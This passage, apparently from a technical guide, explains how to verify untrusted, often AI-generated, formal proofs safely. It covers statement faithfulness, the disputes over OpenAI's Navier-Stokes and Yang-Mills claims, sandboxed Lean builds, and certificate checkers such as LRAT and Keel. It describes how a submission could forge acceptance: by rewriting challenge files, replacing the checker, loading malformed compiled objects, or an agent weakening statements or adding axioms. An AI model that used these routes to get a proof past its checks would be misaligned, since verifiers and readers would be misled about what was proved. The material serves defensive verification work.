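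The checking party should instead limit both the number of shared nodes and the expanded size. It can calculate the expanded size without expanding the formula, by working upwards from p and giving each node a size of one plus the sizes of its parts. For f₄₀ this takes 40 short calculations, and the program can stop as soon as the total passes the limit. Ordinary mathematical terms also share many parts, so a large expanded size is not a sign of bad faith. A party can set a high limit on expanded size if all its tools handle sharing properly, but it needs a lower one if even a single printing or comparison program does not.

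If a model wrote the formula, type checking may take too long before the party counts the nodes. Step 2 then needs its own time limit, or the party can count the nodes straight after parsing.

### Testing for false and empty statements

A formula may pass all of these tests and still be useless as a target. If its hypotheses contradict each other, it is vacuously true, like `target` above, and a proof of it shows nothing of interest. If the formula is false, it has no valid proof, so a prover can only fail or submit a forged one.

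These defects need separate probes. For `target`, the checking party uses an automatic prover to derive `False` from the assumption n < 0, which is easy. Trying to prove the negation of `target` would fail, because `target` is true. The contradiction probe can't detect the defect in "for all natural numbers a and b, (a − b) + b = a", because that statement has no hypotheses that could contradict each other. The negation probe can detect it, because the statement is false in Lean, where subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0. For example, if a is 3 and b is 5, the left side is 0 + 5 = 5.

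If a probe succeeds, the kernel can check the result, which settles the question. If it fails, that shows only that the search found nothing in the time allowed. For an open conjecture, proving the negation may be the research problem itself, and the checking party has to stop searching at some point.

*ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, combines a negation-and-counterexample probe with three other checks: an inspection of axioms, a search for banned tactics and an alignment score. The alignment score estimates whether the formal statement means the same as the informal problem. It uses SBERT, a language model that turns texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. If the lists for a problem and its formalization are dissimilar, the two may not match. A result counts towards the combined measure, Faithful-Pass, only if it passes every check.

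They applied the checks to proofs that the developers of three systems had released. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on the test half of miniF2F, a collection of formalized competition problems, the alignment score marked 15.2% of the items as misaligned, although every proof had passed the axiom inspection. Human experts in a separate project, ReForm, had found a rate within 1.2 percentage points of this. The agreement is encouraging but not conclusive, because the two methods may have rejected different statements. Text similarity is also a crude test for mathematics, where replacing "at least" with "more than" can make a true theorem false.

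Defects of this kind are common in published collections. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over five widely used Lean benchmarks and their variants and obtained 4,833 findings. They could certify 398 of these mechanically, including counterexamples, vacuous theorems and unsound axioms. The rest include many warnings that a person would have to assess.

*Ground False* reports a closer audit of 367 formal statements from ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics. The audit found that 104 statements were false and another 100 were not false but failed to express the original problem, for a total of 56% of the set. Even a perfect negation probe would therefore have found only about half of the bad statements. The team repaired the benchmark using Lean searches, a language model that judged faithfulness, and human review.

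### Problems that leave the answer open

Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. The challenge file then contains a definition hole, a definition that the submission must complete. In an example on Reservoir's `comparator` page, the hole is a number called `large`, and the theorem is 37 < `large`. A submission can define `large` as 38 and prove the theorem by calculation.

The page also gives an example that goes wrong. It is meant to ask whether the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is true or false:

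```lean
def ChallengeSolution : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution := sorry
```

The symbol ↔ means "if and only if". The author wants `ChallengeSolution` to be `True` or `False`, so that the proof settles the conjecture one way or the other. But a submission can fill the hole like this:

```lean
def ChallengeSolution : Prop := RiemannHypothesis
```

The theorem now states that the Riemann Hypothesis is true if and only if the Riemann Hypothesis is true. Its proof takes one step and uses no suspicious axiom. `comparator` checks that the completed definition has the right name and type, among other technical properties, and this one does. According to Reservoir, an additional verifier, possibly a human, must therefore always check the answer.

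For a yes-or-no question, the author can avoid the hole by stating two theorems, the conjecture and its negation, and accepting a proof of either. Numerical answers need a rule about their form, such as requiring a written-out numeral. One Putnam competition problem in Patel's discussion asks how many pairs of subsets of the numbers 1 to 10 meet a certain condition, and its formal version states the answer, 17711. If that number were a hole with no such rule, a submission could define it as "the number of pairs that meet the condition" and then prove that this number equals itself. For more complicated objects, such as a formula or a geometric construction, it's harder to say in advance what counts as an answer, and a person may have to judge.

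### True statements that miss the point

None of these probes can detect whether a true and non-trivial formula expresses what its readers think it does. *Ground False* found such failures in a benchmark, and they also occur when a model formalizes a problem during its own work. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) examined 314 statements that Lean had verified while checking informal answers. An automatic test classed 73.6% as correct and non-trivial, but a manual audit put the faithful share at only about 43%, a rough estimate because one person audited 45 examples. For a problem whose answer is 129, one formalization stated that there is a number n greater than 125 with n = 129, which is true but omits the condition that made 129 the answer.

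Such statements can arise without a model trying to cheat. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems. The models had to write the formal assumptions themselves and could have chosen convenient ones. Their Lean code compiled in 87% to 99% of cases, and the study found no evidence that they systematically gamed the task when they wrote the statement and the proof together. Those models are now old, and logic problems offer less room for misunderstanding than research mathematics.

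The usual safeguard is for a person to compare the two versions. In *M2F*, auditors compared the assumptions and conclusion of every target theorem with the source text, then froze the statements. The team used language models only to decide what to look at first, because a model that reviews a statement may miss the same errors as the model that wrote it. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, a tool that audits the Lean code accompanying a paper. For each theorem, it reports separately whether Lean has a complete proof and whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper.

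Two mathematical claims that OpenAI made in autumn 2026 show how much can depend on the second question, even when nobody has found a fault in the Lean proofs.

### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether a smooth flow can break down is one of the Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had found a solution, and released a paper and a Lean formalization.

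The official problem has four statements, A to D, and proving any one of them solves it. A and B state that a flow with no outside force stays smooth. C and D state that a flow can break down, and they allow an outside force. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), which proposes a way to attack the unforced case, treats A and B as still open. So if OpenAI's proof is right, it solves the prize problem, but it doesn't show that a fluid can break down without an outside force.

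*The Positive Defect Problem* also shows how far a formula can be from its apparent subject. The paper is about the Navier–Stokes equations, but no Navier–Stokes object appears in its Lean code. The Lean theorems, which depend only on the three standard axioms, concern sequences and functions of real numbers, and their hypotheses provide the link to fluids. The paper states this openly.

A month after OpenAI's announcement, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that OpenAI's paper and its Lean code do not contain the same proof. The paper begins with a small example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a "proof" of this that relied on the wrong factorization, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model found the right factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1),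 and Lean accepted the result. This was a valid proof of a true theorem, but the argument they had asked the model to formalize was still wrong.

OpenAI's Lemma 8.6 involves solving an equation for an unknown function on a two-dimensional periodic surface. The paper claims that the solution's derivatives up to order m are bounded in terms of the given function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem requires derivatives up to order m + 5.

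The extra derivative comes from how each version adds up an infinite series. Both split the given function into waves labeled by pairs of whole numbers k. Solving the equation can enlarge a wave by a factor of roughly |k|, and taking m derivatives can enlarge it by |k|ᵐ. If the given function has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴. After both enlargements, they still shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|³, so the sum over all pairs is finite. The Lean proof uses a sum whose terms shrink like 1/|k|⁴, so it needs one more derivative. Its theorem assumes more to reach the same conclusion, so it is weaker than the paper's lemma.

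The second mismatch is in equation (10.19), a bound on the effect of pressure. The paper's bound depends on one measure of the flow's size, while the bound in the Lean code also depends on how steeply the flow varies, and its proof takes a substantially different route. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about each passage, it pointed out the mismatch in just over three minutes, but they describe the manual checking as slow and delicate.

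They do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. OpenAI describes its code repository as formalizing "the results presented in" the paper. That description is accurate if "the results" means the main theorems, but not if it includes the inner lemmas. A mathematician who reads the paper because Lean "verified" it is relying on arguments that Lean never checked.

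A preflight protects only the formulas it includes. Here the main theorem was fixed, but the system that wrote the Lean proof could choose its own lemmas. Someone who wants Lean to check Lemma 8.6 has to put it in the trusted file as well. This is a lot of work for a long paper. Timothy Chow had warned in Rute's discussion that an ordinary referee would find it much harder to match a lemma from a preprint to its Lean version than to check the statement of a well-known conjecture.

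Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. If so, no program could translate every text faithfully. People can still compare two versions of a particular lemma, as the three of them did.

### What the Yang–Mills theorem covers

In the Yang–Mills case, the disagreement is about the main statement. Yang–Mills theory underlies the standard account of electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces. The prize problem is to prove that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of existence but didn't claim to have proved the mass gap.

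Five outside physicists examined the result and said on 10 November that they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They checked that the Lean formalization, about a million lines long, corresponded to the existence half of the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the accompanying 1,147-page proof in ordinary language. This division of work is reasonable if the kernel checked the formal proof correctly. Edward Witten, who wrote the official problem description with Arthur Jaffe, called the result a "very important milestone".

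Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, disputes that it solves half the problem. In *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, written when OpenAI had released only its announcement, he complained that the company hadn't explained what it meant by "existence". It might have meant existence in a finite volume, for example, which is less than the problem requires. After the release, he objected that OpenAI had proved only "weak existence", which means showing that a series of approximations has a limit without showing what the limit is like. Jaffe and Witten's description excludes weak existence. A solution must also establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap and the axioms expected of a quantum field theory.

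In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit adds that the physicists' assessments mainly compare the Lean code with OpenAI's plain-language claims. The code can match those claims even if they fall short of the official problem. Mint instead describes the check as a comparison with the problem itself. Woit also rejects OpenAI's description of a related result as a "unified completion of the Standard Model", because the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles mass.

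The committee's judgment deserves weight, particularly since Woit himself lists Jaffe as a member, and Jaffe presumably knows what his own problem description was meant to exclude. But that judgment doesn't answer Woit's objection, which is about specific properties. Settling it requires comparing each property stated in the Lean theorem about the limit with the official requirements.

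## Running untrusted proof code with fixed permissions

Once the original formula is fixed, the checking party can turn to the submission. It first has to build it, which means having Lean turn the source files into proof terms. This is more dangerous than the kernel check that follows. Tactics are programs written in Lean, and Lean's manual notes that an author can use a new tactic as soon as it is defined. A proof file can therefore contain programs and run them while Lean is still reading the file. One harmless line is enough to show this:

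```lean
#eval IO.println "this ran during the build"
```

A Lean file can contain a command that prints a message during the build, whether or not the file proves anything. The same command can call functions that read, write or delete files, and so can a custom tactic in the middle of a proof.

Every later check is a program that reads files from disk. If the submitted code has replaced the checker, the replacement can print "accepted" for anything. If the code has rewritten the challenge file to state an easier theorem, an intact checker will correctly report that the submission proves the easier theorem. A hash of the statement helps only if the submitted code can't change the recorded hash or the program that compares it. This is why the Lean Language Reference says that no further check is meaningful on a compromised machine.

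The risk also exists outside competitions with prize money. In *Can Lean REPL/LeanInteract be sandboxed?*, Voss (2025) described a service that sends users' text to a language model and runs the Lean code the model returns. He suspected that this would let users run arbitrary code on the server. One reply pointed him to Mathlib's automated builds, which already run in a sandbox, where a program has only the permissions granted to it.

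### Logical and operating-system permissions

The checking party needs to fix two kinds of permission before it builds anything. The first kind, logical permissions, covers the axioms and inference rules that a proof may use. The kernel contains the rules, and a user of `comparator` lists the permitted axioms in a configuration file. A submission can declare its own axioms, but this doesn't add them to the list, and `comparator` rejects a target theorem that depends on an unlisted axiom.

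While the submitted code runs, operating-system permissions control which files it may read or change, whether it may use the network, and which other programs it may start.

The submission must not be able to widen either set. The logical limit depends on the operating-system limit, because code that could edit the configuration file could add `sorryAx` to the permitted axioms. To enforce the operating-system limit, `comparator` has used landrun, which relies on Landlock, a Linux security feature. A process restricted by Landlock cannot lift the restriction, and any program the process starts inherits it.

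*Lean Eval*, LeanEval's guide to a benchmark scored by `comparator`, shows how little a solver needs to control. The solver writes `Submission.lean` and any helper files. The benchmark provides the statement, the configuration, the build instructions and a short "bridge" file, which restates the theorem and proves it by citing the solver's version. According to LeanEval's security notes from May 2026, each scoring run takes the benchmark's files from a clean copy. Under the newer guide, a solver may choose between two approved versions of Lean but can't supply their own.

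### What the sandbox allows

`comparator` builds the challenge and the solution separately, each under landrun. Reservoir lists the permissions. During a build, the code may read the entire file system but write only to `/dev`, where Linux presents devices as files, and `.lake`, the project directory where Lean's build tool puts its output. A separate run, which may write only to `/dev`, then exports the compiled proof as text. In the discussion Hanson started in January 2026, Henrik Böving, who developed `comparator`, said these permissions also block all network access.

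The permissions are still broader than they need to be. Submitted code can read private files, although without a network it has few places to send them. Böving was also uneasy about letting it write to `/dev` and asked for suggestions for a smaller set of permissions. This write access makes the rule against running `comparator` from a privileged account more important, because Linux normally stops ordinary accounts from writing directly to the disks.

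The recommended command for starting `comparator` also restricts Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. These sockets are risky in a sandbox because a program outside could carry out requests from the code inside. According to Reservoir, the restriction guards against a vulnerability in landrun that Linux 7.1 will fix.

The rule against compiling the solution before `comparator` runs is harder to follow. In *Does anyone use Comparator?*, a discussion that Rute began in December 2025, Boris Alexeev, who uses AI on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, said the rule gave him pause because he has usually compiled parts of a solution many times before it is finished. Rute answered that authors can compile as often as they like, as long as the challenge file is stored somewhere safe and the final check runs on a fresh machine. He also thought it worthwhile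 to run `comparator` on a machine where the solution had already been compiled, because he thought the attacks that the rule prevents were beyond current AI.

That opinion is harder to rely on now. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) credits OpenAI's internal models with finding three ways to prove `False`, and an OpenAI agent turned one of them into two working exploits. People had set the models to look for these faults, which were in Lean's kernel and runtime and did not involve attacking a challenge file. But finding and exploiting them took at least as much skill as rewriting a file would, and using a fresh machine costs little.

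### Testing the confinement

According to LeanEval's security notes, the landrun sandbox, in the mode that `comparator` uses, silently runs code without any confinement if the Linux version doesn't support Landlock. LeanEval therefore tests the sandbox before every evaluation. A test submission tries to write to one place inside the permitted directory and four outside it, and the evaluation goes ahead only if the inside write succeeds and the other four fail.

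A second test covers environment variables, the named settings that a program inherits from the process that started it. Servers often store passwords and access keys in them. The test adds fake secrets to these variables and confirms that the submitted code can read none of the secrets. It checks the names of the variables the code can read against a list of five permitted names, rather than searching for known kinds of secret, so it also detects kinds that nobody anticipated.

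The build has to write to `.lake`, so LeanEval also checked whether submitted code could alter the compiled proof between the build and the export. In May 2026, the code could not do this because the sandbox prevented it from starting any program except Lean. According to the notes, this is a strong assumption to depend on, and maintainers should repeat the test whenever they update `comparator`, landrun or Lean.

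Confinement also has to cover every place where submitted code runs. LeanEval's notes divide an evaluation into 18 steps, from downloading the files to the final kernel check, and only one of them, the sandboxed build of the solution, runs the solver's code. The preparation step runs outside the sandbox, so it must not build anything a submitter controls. A change in April 2026 broke this rule, and the maintainers reversed it in May.

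Even when all these tests pass, the result is reliable only if the sandbox, operating system and hardware work as intended, and the exporter, `comparator` and at least one of the kernels it runs are correct. The checking party must also be able to trust everything the challenge file imports, including any compiled copy of Mathlib that the party downloads to save time. A party that doesn't trust landrun can have the solution built elsewhere and supply the compiled directory, which `comparator` then uses without rebuilding the solution.

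The newer LeanEval guide replaces landrun with bubblewrap, another Linux sandbox. The guide tells users to install bubblewrap and Lean outside any directory that a submission can write to. Before starting `comparator`, the test program removes the project's own directories from the program search path so that a submission can't substitute its own program for one of the checking tools.

### Why the proof leaves as text

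When Lean loads a compiled `.olean` file, it follows the pointers inside, which are numbers giving the locations of other objects. This is safe if Lean wrote the file from valid objects, but in an attacker's file, a pointer may lead anywhere, or an object may have a form that no ordinary Lean program could create.

The text export lists only names, types and terms, one after another. A program that reads it has to build each object itself, using Lean's ordinary operations. The text can describe a wrong proof, which the kernel should reject, but it can't insert a ready-made object into the checker's memory.

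This difference explains why Hanson's malformed number got past `lean4checker` and SafeVerify but not `comparator`. An `.olean` file preserves an object exactly as it was in memory, even if it is invalid. The text format represents a number only by its digits, so `comparator` read back an ordinary number, and the proof no longer type-checked.

SafeVerify's developer released a fix for this case within six hours. Böving had already argued in the same discussion that the specific number didn't matter, because other malformed objects would almost certainly work too and no kernel can check every pointer it follows. In his view, everyday Lean is designed for well-meaning users and takes shortcuts for speed, while separate checkers exist for everyone else. SafeVerify's own instructions suggest compiling a submission in a sandbox and then passing it the resulting `.olean` files. The sandbox protects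 the machine during the build but does not fix the problem with the file format.

Exporting the `.olean` file still requires reading it, so `comparator` runs the exporter in a separate, confined process. Böving explained why in *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025). If a malformed file takes control of the exporter, the exporter can still only send text to the verifier. If both ran in one process, the file might make the verifier report that it had accepted a proof when it had not.

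According to Lean's release notes, exporting doesn't protect against every kernel bug. A program that reads plain data can also have memory faults. One of the three faults that OpenAI's models found was in the counter Lean uses to track the number of references to an object. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, a specially constructed input could make the counter overflow and corrupt the official kernel's memory. According to The Lean Language Reference, kernels not built on Lean's runtime were unaffected.

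### What `comparator` costs its users

Speed matters little when someone is checking a finished result. In October 2025, Böving's computer took 20 seconds on one processor core to check a solution to an Erdős problem along with all of Mathlib. Building, exporting and parsing took most of that time.

Setting up the tool was harder. Rute found the landrun requirement "quite onerous" because it meant installing the programming language Go and working on Linux, which nothing else in Lean required. The exporter also had to match the project's version of Lean, and Hanson spent part of a day on an "incompatible header" error before an older version worked. Thomas Zhu said that the team behind the AI system Seed-Prover, of which Zhu was a member, had used neither `comparator` nor SafeVerify for its results. It had used a cruder check for errors, `sorry` warnings and extra axioms, and had also compared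 the statements for final submissions. According to LeanEval, `comparator`, the exporter and both kernels now come with Lean, so bubblewrap is the only extra program to install.

`comparator` also rejects some valid proofs. With the usual three axioms permitted, it rejects every proof by native evaluation, including correct ones. Other rejections are accidental. In December 2025, the tool rejected a very small file from Jason Gross that used the permitted axiom `Quot.sound`, because the kernel reported that Lean's definition of equality was unknown. Böving suspected that the replay code was loading declarations in the wrong order, a problem that wouldn't appear in larger files if they loaded equality earlier for some other reason. Such a failure isn't evidence against the proof, and is a reason to repair the checker and run it again.

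These measures don't protect someone who opens the submission in an editor to read it. Vlad Tsyrklevich pointed out in Hanson's discussion that following a Lean proof properly means running it interactively on the reader's own machine, usually without a sandbox. He was more worried about this than about forged proofs. A cautious reader can run the editor in a sandbox, or wait for the verdict and read only the short challenge file.

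### A list of permitted commands in Rocq

A checker can refuse most of the commands that would run arbitrary code, instead of confining that code. *ProsaBuddy* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. Its language-model agents prove that tasks in a real-time system, such as the controller of a machine, always finish on time. In the main test, the agents proved 17 of 24 theorems. Liu and colleagues expected that an agent might "cheat" by changing the statement, weakening a definition or adding an axiom, so they audit each proof in a separate process that shares no Rocq session with the agents.

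The agents work in a sandbox where they can read the approved libraries but not change or recompile them. When an agent submits a file, the audit has three steps:

1. Rocq compiles the file, and its kernel must accept the proof.
2. A plug-in extracts the syntax tree of the proof body. Every command in it must either advance the proof or ask for information.
3. The audit compares the rest of the file with a copy saved before the agent started. The only permitted changes are imports from two approved libraries at the top.

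A proof body may contain tactics and library searches, but not `Axiom`, `Notation` or `Declare ML Module`, which loads compiled code into Rocq.

The rules exclude a good deal of ordinary mathematics. If an agent states and proves a helper lemma just above the target theorem, the third step rejects the file, even if it is correct, because the text outside the proof body has changed. Moving the lemma into the proof body doesn't help, because the second step forbids commands that start a new proof. The agent has to prove the fact as an intermediate step of the main proof, and again in any other theorem that needs it. `comparator` allows helper lemmas, new notation and custom tactics because it examines the finished terms rather than the source text.

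Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the audit can reject valid proofs. The agent can rewrite a rejected proof, so a wrongful rejection usually leads only to another attempt. It would be a bigger setback for a person who had already finished the work.

The audit searches the source text for forbidden commands, but the Rocq kernel checks a term that tactics produce from that text. To conclude that the term is as clean as the text, one must trust the compiler, the permitted tactics, the two libraries, the plug-in and the audit script, as well as the kernel. Nobody has formally verified the audit. Also listing the finished theorem's axioms, as `comparator` does, would reduce the reliance on this other software.

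A stricter arrangement gives the agent no file to edit. In *ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026), the agent works on a Rocq proof through four tools, and the only one that changes anything adds or replaces lines of the proof script. The surrounding program keeps the agent from altering the theorem. The agent is also not allowed to use commands that postpone or skip part of a proof. This arrangement suits a team that runs its own agent, but it offers no protection when the team receives a finished proof from elsewhere.

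### Certificates without code

The build is dangerous only because the submission is a program. Some certificate formats contain no code at all. SAT solvers, which decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula, can write their refutations in a format called LRAT. Take these four conditions on a and c, with a third variable b:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a, or c
4. not a, or not c

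No assignment satisfies all four, and an LRAT certificate of this takes two lines, with the numbers 1, 2 and 3 standing for a, b and c:

```text
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line adds condition 5, which is "a", and cites conditions 1 and 2. To check it, the program assumes that a is false. Condition 1 then makes b true, and condition 2 fails, so a must be true. The next line adds an empty condition, which nothing can satisfy, and cites 5, 3 and 4. Condition 5 makes a true, condition 3 makes c true, and condition 4 fails. The zeros only mark where each list ends.

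To check the certificate, a program reads numbers and follows these steps, so the solver's code never runs on the checking machine. A bug in that program could still make it mishandle a malicious file, but it is much smaller than a proof assistant that runs tactics, so there is less code to protect.

The format has other drawbacks. The solver has to record every step in detail, and someone has to translate the original problem into such conditions and show that the translation is right. A checker that follows the citations strictly will also reject a true step if its list of citations is incomplete. If the first line cited only condition 1, the check would stop after making b true without reaching a contradiction, even though "a" follows from the four conditions. A format for true-or-false variables also can't directly express most mathematics, such as a proof by induction about all natural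 numbers.

Lean's text export has no such limit, because it can hold any Lean proof term, and it contains no code to run. In principle, a prover could submit the export instead of the source, so the checking party wouldn't have to build the proof. But the prover would need to use a compatible version of Lean, and people would receive a file that is much harder to read than the source.

According to the Lean 4.12.0 release notes, Lean's `bv_decide` tactic gets an LRAT certificate from an external solver. The certificate is only data, but Lean checks it with compiled code and records the result as an axiom. `comparator` therefore rejects the proof if only the usual three axioms are allowed, even when the certificate is correct.

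## Replaying the certificate from a fresh state

Once the submission is exported as text, the checking party no longer has to run anything the prover wrote, but it must still decide whether the exported file proves the original formula. This takes seven steps, each of which catches a forgery that the others would miss.

1. Start a new process with an empty environment. A process that inherits the prover's environment also inherits whatever the prover added without a kernel check, such as Limperg's `falso`.
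2. Load the original formula and its definitions from the trusted file. If the program takes them from the submission instead, the prover decides what it has to prove.
3. Read the certificate as data. If the program loads ready-made objects or runs submitted code, either could take control of it before the check begins.
4. Send each declaration through the kernel after the declarations it mentions, and add it to the environment only if the kernel accepts it. Otherwise, two false theorems can prove each other.
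5. Look up the target theorem in the new environment and compare its statement, and every definition the statement uses, with the original. Otherwise, a correct proof of 0 = 0 can pass under the name of a famous conjecture.
6. List every axiom the theorem depends on and compare the list with the permitted set. Otherwise, the certificate can declare an axiom of type `False` and derive the theorem from it.
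7. Accept only if every step succeeded. A program that accepts whenever it has seen no error will also accept if one of the steps never ran.

An empty environment lacks even the natural numbers, so the certificate has to include every library declaration the proof uses. For a proof based on Mathlib, this is a lot of material. Anyone who has already checked their own copy of Mathlib may prefer to start from that copy, which then becomes part of the trusted base.

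The order in the fourth step matters because proofs cite other theorems by name. Suppose a certificate contains these two declarations:

```lean
theorem first : False := second
theorem second : False := first
```

Lean would reject this as source text, but someone could still write the equivalent data file. If a program loaded both statements and then checked each proof against them, both would pass, because the proof of `first` needs something of type `False` and `second` is declared to have that type. In a replay from nothing, the kernel reaches `first`, finds no `second` in the environment and rejects the certificate. If the lines were swapped, it would reject `second` for the same reason. A program can find a suitable order by checking whatever a declaration mentions before the declaration itself, and by rejecting the certificate if this leads back to a declaration it is still checking.

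### One certificate, two formulas

Certificates from SAT solvers are short enough to show by hand why the formula has to come from the trusted file. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, introduces the LRAT format with four conditions, or clauses, on two variables:

1. x₁ or x₂
2. x₁ or not x₂
3. not x₁, or x₂
4. not x₁, or not x₂

There are four ways to make x₁ and x₂ true or false, and each clause rules out one of them, so the formula has no solution. The certificate has the same two lines as the one in the previous section, which refuted a different formula:

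```text
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

As before, the first line adds lemma 5, "x₁", because clauses 1 and 2, its hints, can't both hold if x₁ is false.

The second line adds lemma 6, the empty clause, with hints 5, 3 and 4. Lemma 5 makes x₁ true, clause 3 then makes x₂ true, and this makes both literals in clause 4 false. The checker assumed nothing this time, so the formula itself is unsatisfiable.

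An LRAT certificate refers to the original clauses by number without including them. It therefore proves nothing until someone supplies the clauses, and the result depends on who supplies them.

Now suppose the original formula has only clauses 1 to 3. It has a solution, with x₁ and x₂ both true. The prover reports that it has none and sends the same two lines, along with its own file listing all four clauses.

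If the checker takes its clauses from the prover's file, it repeats the calculation above and accepts the certificate. Each step is valid, and the four clauses do contradict one another, but clause 4 isn't in the original problem. If the checker takes its clauses from the original problem, the first line still passes, because it needs only clauses 1 and 2. On the second line, the checker makes x₁ and x₂ true, looks for clause 4, doesn't find it and rejects the certificate.

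The prover can't repair this by adding clause 4 as a lemma. The program would check the lemma by assuming it is false, which makes x₁ and x₂ both true. All three original clauses hold in that case, so it would find no contradiction. LRAT also has RAT steps, which can add a clause that doesn't follow from the others, as long as a formula that had a solution still has one afterwards. Clause 4 would remove the only solution, so a RAT step can't add it either.

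LRAT certificates deliberately leave out the original formula's clauses. Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, developed LRAT from an earlier format, GRIT, whose certificates included them. A GRIT checker had to confirm that each of those clauses occurred in the formula, and LRAT made that step unnecessary. In the checker they verified in Coq, the formula and the certificate are separate inputs. The main theorem states that, for every formula and every source of certificate steps, the formula has no solution if the checker returns "true". Because this holds for every source of steps, the prover can remain untrusted. In their set-up, an unverified program adds the hints to a solver's proof, and they point out that it might even produce a good certificate from an incorrect proof.

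### When the solver misreads the question

Philipp found a real counterpart to the missing clause when testing Sundance, a new solver for program verification. Scripts for such solvers can add assumptions temporarily with a `push` command and withdraw them with `pop`. Sundance ignored both commands and put every assumption into one problem. For a script whose only contradiction involved a withdrawn assumption, it reported that the problem had no solution and produced a proof. Philipp's formally verified LRAT checker correctly accepted the proof, because it was a valid refutation of the clauses Sundance had written.

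To prevent this, Philipp's own checkers for such scripts use a separate parser. They trace the final contradiction back through the hints to the assumptions it uses, and certify the result only if each of those assumptions is in force at that point in the script. Otherwise, they report a weaker verdict that lists the assumptions actually refuted and never counts as certified.

The trusted side can misread a formula too. The widely used checker drat-trim treated a number with a leading zero as octal, so it read variable 010 as variable 8. It then found a contradiction between two clauses about different variables and accepted a proof that a satisfiable formula had no solution. A companion program, lrat-check, did not require the hints for the empty clause to lead to a contradiction. Both programs are unverified, and reading the right file doesn't correct either fault.

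Philipp's fast LRAT checker has a theorem that also covers parsing. If the checker accepts, the bytes of the input file parse to a formula that has no solution. AI agents wrote the checker and its proof, and the program verifier Verus checked them. People still have to review the description of the file format that the theorem relies on, but this is easier than reviewing the parser.

### Keel and the assumed formula

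Some certificates contain the formula they refute, so the checker has to compare that formula with the original. Linux, for example, lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the core of the operating system, and a built-in verifier rejects any that it can't show to be safe.

The verifier sometimes rejects safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes one that writes twice into an 800-byte buffer. The first write fills s bytes, where s is between 0 and 800. The second starts at position s and is at most 800 − s bytes long, so it always ends by byte 800. But the verifier tracks the second write's starting position and length separately, each as "between 0 and 800", so it calculates that the write might end at byte 1,600.

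In a proposed extension of Linux, the verifier can ask for a proof instead of refusing. Simplified slightly, it writes the danger as a formula:

0 ≤ s ≤ 800 and s + (800 − s) > 800

If no value of s satisfies this formula, the write is safe. An untrusted solver outside the core supplies a refutation, which takes 33 steps and 852 bytes in this example. Keel is a formally verified checker for these refutations.

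Every certificate must contain exactly one ASSUME step, which introduces the formula to be refuted. In the example it comes near the end, after 30 steps that establish general facts such as s + (800 − s) = 800. The last two steps take "the end is greater than 800" from the assumed formula and derive a contradiction. Keel compares the assumed formula with the one the Linux verifier built and allows them to differ only in variable names.

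Without that comparison, anyone could easily forge a certificate by adding "false" as an assumption and stopping there, since the last line would already be the required contradiction.

Keel's soundness theorem would still be true in that case. It covers a version of the checker written as a functional program in Lean. If this program accepts a certificate, no assignment of values satisfies the formula that the certificate assumes, and no assignment satisfies "false". A second theorem connects the certificate to Linux. It covers the roughly 6,600 lines of C that run inside the operating system. If this C program accepts a certificate, the certificate assumes the formula that Linux supplied, and the Lean program also accepts the certificate. Together, the theorems guarantee that an accepted formula from Linux has no solution.

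Cai and colleagues prove the first theorem by following the certificate step by step. For each of the 50 rules, they show that its conclusion holds whenever the assumed formula and the earlier conclusions hold. The final conclusion is "false", which never holds, so the assumed formula can never hold either.

The guarantee doesn't cover the formula itself, so if the Linux verifier encodes the unsafe condition incorrectly, Keel will check a refutation of the wrong formula. The trusted base also includes the C compiler and the description of machine arithmetic. Neither theorem guarantees that Keel will accept every valid certificate.

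Comparing the formulas also wouldn't have protected the unverified checker that Keel replaces, in which Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs. One of its rules simplified a comparison between two products without requiring enough bits to hold them. A product that is too large wraps around to a negative number, so the rule could produce a false equation. A certificate can derive a contradiction from a false equation without using the assumed formula, and the team forged a certificate that the old checker accepted for every formula. Keel's version of the rule requires enough bits.

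The stricter checks don't seem to reject valid programs that the old checker accepted. Of 1,588 real program files, Linux loaded the same 1,226 with Keel as with the old checker. In a separate set of test certificates, Keel accepted 16 valid ones that the old checker had rejected.

### Following the definitions

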